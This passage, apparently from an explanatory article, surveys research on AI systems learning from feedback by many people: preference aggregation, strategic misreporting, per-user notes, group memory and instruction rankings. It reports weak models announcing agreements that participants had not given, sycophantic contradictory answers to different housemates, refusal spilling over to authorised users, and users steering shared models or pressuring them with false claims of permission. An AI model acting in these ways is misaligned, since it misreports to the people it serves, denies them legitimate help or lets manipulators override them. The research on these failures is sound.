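Adding a neutral style to the choice between formal and casual shows why this matters. In this hypothetical example, each group values its favourite style at 10, the neutral style at 9 and the other group's favourite at 0. The last column shows what happens if the casual group pretends to like the neutral style best.

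| Reply | Average value | Borda count, everyone honest | Borda count, casual group pretends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Neutral | 9 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Casual | 4 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Everybody would be nearly satisfied with the neutral style, but the reward model scores the formal one highest. More comparisons wouldn't help. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the average values from comparisons alone, however many it has. The problem disappears in some cases, such as when hidden differences between people affect every answer in the same random way, but a split between two groups doesn't affect answers that way.

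The theorem covers choices between pairs of answers drawn evenly from all possible answers, so it doesn't apply directly to spoken corrections. A developer would first have to convert each remark into a comparison, such as "a casual version would be better than this one". These pairs would be drawn very unevenly, since people can only correct answers they have received, and satisfied users mostly say nothing. The resulting scores wouldn't necessarily follow the Borda count, but they would still blend the groups' preferences. If a developer trains the policy directly on the remarks, with no reward model, the two-group calculation is a better guide than the theorem.

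A spoken correction can also include context that a comparison leaves out. A user who says "Too stiff, this is for my sister" explains why the email should be casual, and a system that keeps the explanation can avoid applying that preference to everybody. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) adds that people often mix praise with criticism or are unsure what they want, which a single score doesn't show.

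As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer. A wide range indicates that people probably disagree about it. They tested this on a public set of comparisons in which some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The answers explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness judgements and 0.77 for the harmlessness judgements, but only 0.53 for the two combined, so the method detected the conflict without labels showing which criterion each rater had used.

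They then ranked answers by the bottom of each answer's range of scores instead of the middle. An ordinary reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of prompts designed to trick chatbots. One version of the new method reduced this to 13%, with only a small loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness. Without the cautious ranking, the same version did worse than the ordinary model, at 32%, so detecting disagreement wasn't enough. But the cautious ranking gives any group that strongly dislikes an answer something close to a veto, whether or not the group has a good reason.

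### People who push on purpose

In the example with three styles, the casual group gains by pretending to prefer neutral replies. Its members then get a style they value at 9 instead of one they value at 0. This lie also produces the best average result, but other lies can do a lot of damage.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for one existing method, a single person who misreports their preferences can make the result almost as bad as possible in the worst case. In the paper's example, one person disagrees with all the others and gets their way by exaggerating a preference about something nobody cares about.

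Removing the incentive to lie can greatly reduce people's average satisfaction. In the worst case, a method that never rewards lying achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average, where $k$ is the number of people. The proof uses a classic result about voting: a rule that nobody can manipulate must either always obey the same person or always choose between the same two options.

Their remedy allows a small incentive to lie in return for a much better result. It estimates each person's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature of an answer, with an allowance for uncertainty. Suppose five people want formality levels of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 out of 10. If the last person claims to want 10, the mean rises from 5 to 5.4, but the median stays at 5. The guarantee holds only if the system can set each feature independently, so that making an answer more formal doesn't also make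 it longer. It also requires plenty of feedback from each person, and a visitor who makes two remarks in the kitchen won't provide enough. The median also doesn't reflect how much people care, so it wouldn't help the students who need the Pell Grant.

Some users may want to do harm, not just get their own way. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that such users could exploit the self-distillation method to steer a model gradually, through repeated updates. Gradual steering is worrying because each remark could look like an ordinary complaint. The harm can also spread in a shared model. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that one ordinary user's feedback could change what the model told everybody.

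### Separate notes for each person

The obvious remedy is to learn each person's preferences separately. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, built an agent that keeps notes on each user. If a request is ambiguous and the notes don't help, the agent asks a question before it acts. If it still gets the task wrong, the user corrects it and the agent updates its notes, leaving the model's weights unchanged.

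Language models played the users, but a program judged the purchases in the shopping tasks. In the household tasks, 40 users with deliberately odd tastes asked for things like a favourite drink, and the right choice often depended on whether they were tired or unwell. The agent learned each user's tastes and took a test with no feedback. Then the tastes changed, and the agent had another chance to learn before taking a second test. The table shows the percentage of tasks it got right.

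| What the agent could use | Household, original tastes | Household, changed tastes | Shopping, original tastes | Shopping, changed tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Notes from questions | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Notes from corrections | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Notes from both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

After tastes changed in the household tasks, the agent that only asked questions did worse than the one without notes, because it relied on its old notes and stopped asking. In the shopping tasks, it did much better than the agent without notes, even after the change. Corrections mattered more than questions in every test. Adding questions to corrections raised success by only 0.5 to 3.4 points, although it also prevented many early mistakes.

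Liang and colleagues give a formula for how the expected number of mistakes grows:

$$O\!\left(K+\gamma T m^{-k}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the number of times a user's taste changes, $T$ is the number of tasks, $\gamma$ is the share of tasks that are ambiguous, $k$ is the number of questions the agent asks about each ambiguous task, and $m$ is the number of equally informative answers to each question. Leaving out constant factors, an agent with 1,000 tasks, of which 200 are ambiguous, would make about 100 mistakes on the ambiguous ones if it asked one yes-or-no question about each, and 25 if it asked three. Asking more questions doesn't reduce the $K$ term, because an agent that is confident in an outdated note doesn't ask.

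Keeping separate notes for each person works well for differences in taste, provided that the system can recognise the speaker, but badly for disagreements about facts. An assistant that tells one housemate that the metal-rimmed mug is microwave-safe and the other that it isn't is being sycophantic. Separate notes also can't help when the system has to do the same thing for everybody.

### Asking a group

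Asking questions is less useful in a group, because people may give different answers. It can uncover missing information, but if one housemate wants the mugs on the counter and the other wants them in the cupboard, asking both only confirms that they disagree.

Models struggle to deal with several people even when a solution exists. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, had models arrange meetings between simulated people with different free times. The best of 26 models, GLM-5.3, succeeded 80.1% of the time. When a single organiser answered for everybody, using the same timetables, the success rates of the four models tested rose by 15 to 32 percentage points, so much of the difficulty had come from keeping track of separate people. Some weaker models announced an agreement without asking everyone, and one announced an agreement after a participant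 had clearly said they couldn't come.

### Keeping track of who said what

A shared system can't weigh one person's correction against another's unless it remembers who made each one. Most memory systems were built for one user and replace the older of two conflicting remarks with the newer. That is fine when one person has switched to tea, but it's a mistake when the newer remark came from somebody else.

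*GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested AI memory systems on long, machine-written workplace conversations, with questions whose right answer could depend on who was asking. The best system averaged 46.0% correct, and only 27.1% on questions about information that had changed. A simple keyword search averaged 43.2%, better than most of the purpose-built memory systems. The researchers kept only questions that a basic search system had failed to answer, so the scores are lower than they would be in ordinary use.

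*SpeakerMem-R1* (2026) proposes recording who made a remark separately from who it is about. If Dana's brother says "Dana hates the blue mug," the remark is about Dana, but Dana may not agree. The paper also warns that summaries of a group's conversation can turn a minority opinion into a consensus. The note "the household wants mugs put away" would leave out that one housemate had asked for the opposite.

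A system can remember a remark and still use it badly. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One Assistant, Many Memories*, using 50 real Chinese group chats that included an AI assistant, with about 80,000 messages. In one chat, nine people planned a trip for 1 May and later agreed to leave on 30 April. The assistant then had to write a reminder about tickets and costs, and it lost points if it gave the old date.

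The best memory system recalled facts slightly better than the same model with the whole conversation in its context, scoring 0.621 to 0.570. But it was much worse at using those facts to help, scoring 0.247 to 0.431. Conflict lowered the score for helping even with the whole conversation in context, from 0.505 when a request depended on one fact to 0.303 when it depended on a fact that somebody had changed.

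These conflicts were easy in one respect, because the assistant only had to notice that the group had already settled them. If a disagreement is still open, a system with a perfect record of who said what can detect it but can't tell from the record whom to follow.

### Deciding who is in charge

An AI system can decide whom to follow if the people correcting it are ranked. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) gives each instruction a numbered rank. When two instructions conflict, the model should obey the higher-ranked one, or the later one if their ranks are equal. That tie-break would be a poor rule for two housemates, since each could overrule the other by speaking last. Models also perform poorly with long rankings. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) reports that the best of 13 models scored 42.7% on a test of this scheme with up to twelve ranks.

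Models follow simpler rankings better, but not reliably. In another of Yang, Zhu and colleagues' tests, several simulated employees gave a model instructions at once, and it had to carry out the right ones. For example, a chief executive might tell it to halt a project and announce the decision, while an engineer tells it to carry on. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% when the instructions were compatible to 86.8% when they conflicted. GLM-5.3's fell less, from 94.2% to 91.2%.

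The researchers tried two ways to help some older models. In one, they gave the models a verified list of everyone's rank and a procedure for resolving conflicts. This raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy by 7.3 points but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 5.8, and the changes for two other models could have been due to chance. In the other, they deleted every request from lower-ranking people before the model saw it. This raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 15.3 points but didn't help Qwen3-30B, perhaps because the deleted requests contained useful context.

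Job titles can also distract a model from the actual ranking. When the researchers gave the most authority to the person with the most junior title, and explained that authority followed responsibility for the task, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 6.7 points. The other three models did about as well as before.

People who overstep their authority can make a system less useful to everyone else. In a test where a model guarded confidential information, some simulated users tried to get it by pressuring the model or falsely claiming permission. All four models tested served authorised users better when those users were alone. GPT-5.2 scored 99.5 for helping authorised users when they were alone, but 60.3 when others were present. So if a guest keeps asking a robot to unlock the cabinet, the robot may start refusing its owner as well.

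The strongest objection to a ranking is that somebody has to choose it. Yang, Zhu and colleagues say their fixed hierarchy is part of their test, not a recommendation, because ranking people by seniority could entrench unequal power at work. They would base authority on ownership, delegation and consent, and let users contest the assistant's decisions. That would work fairly well for the locked cabinet, which has an owner. It would help less with the parents who disagree about their teenager, because they have equal authority and the person most affected has none. It also wouldn't settle questions of fact, because the head of the office can be as wrong as anyone else about the metal-rimmed mugs.
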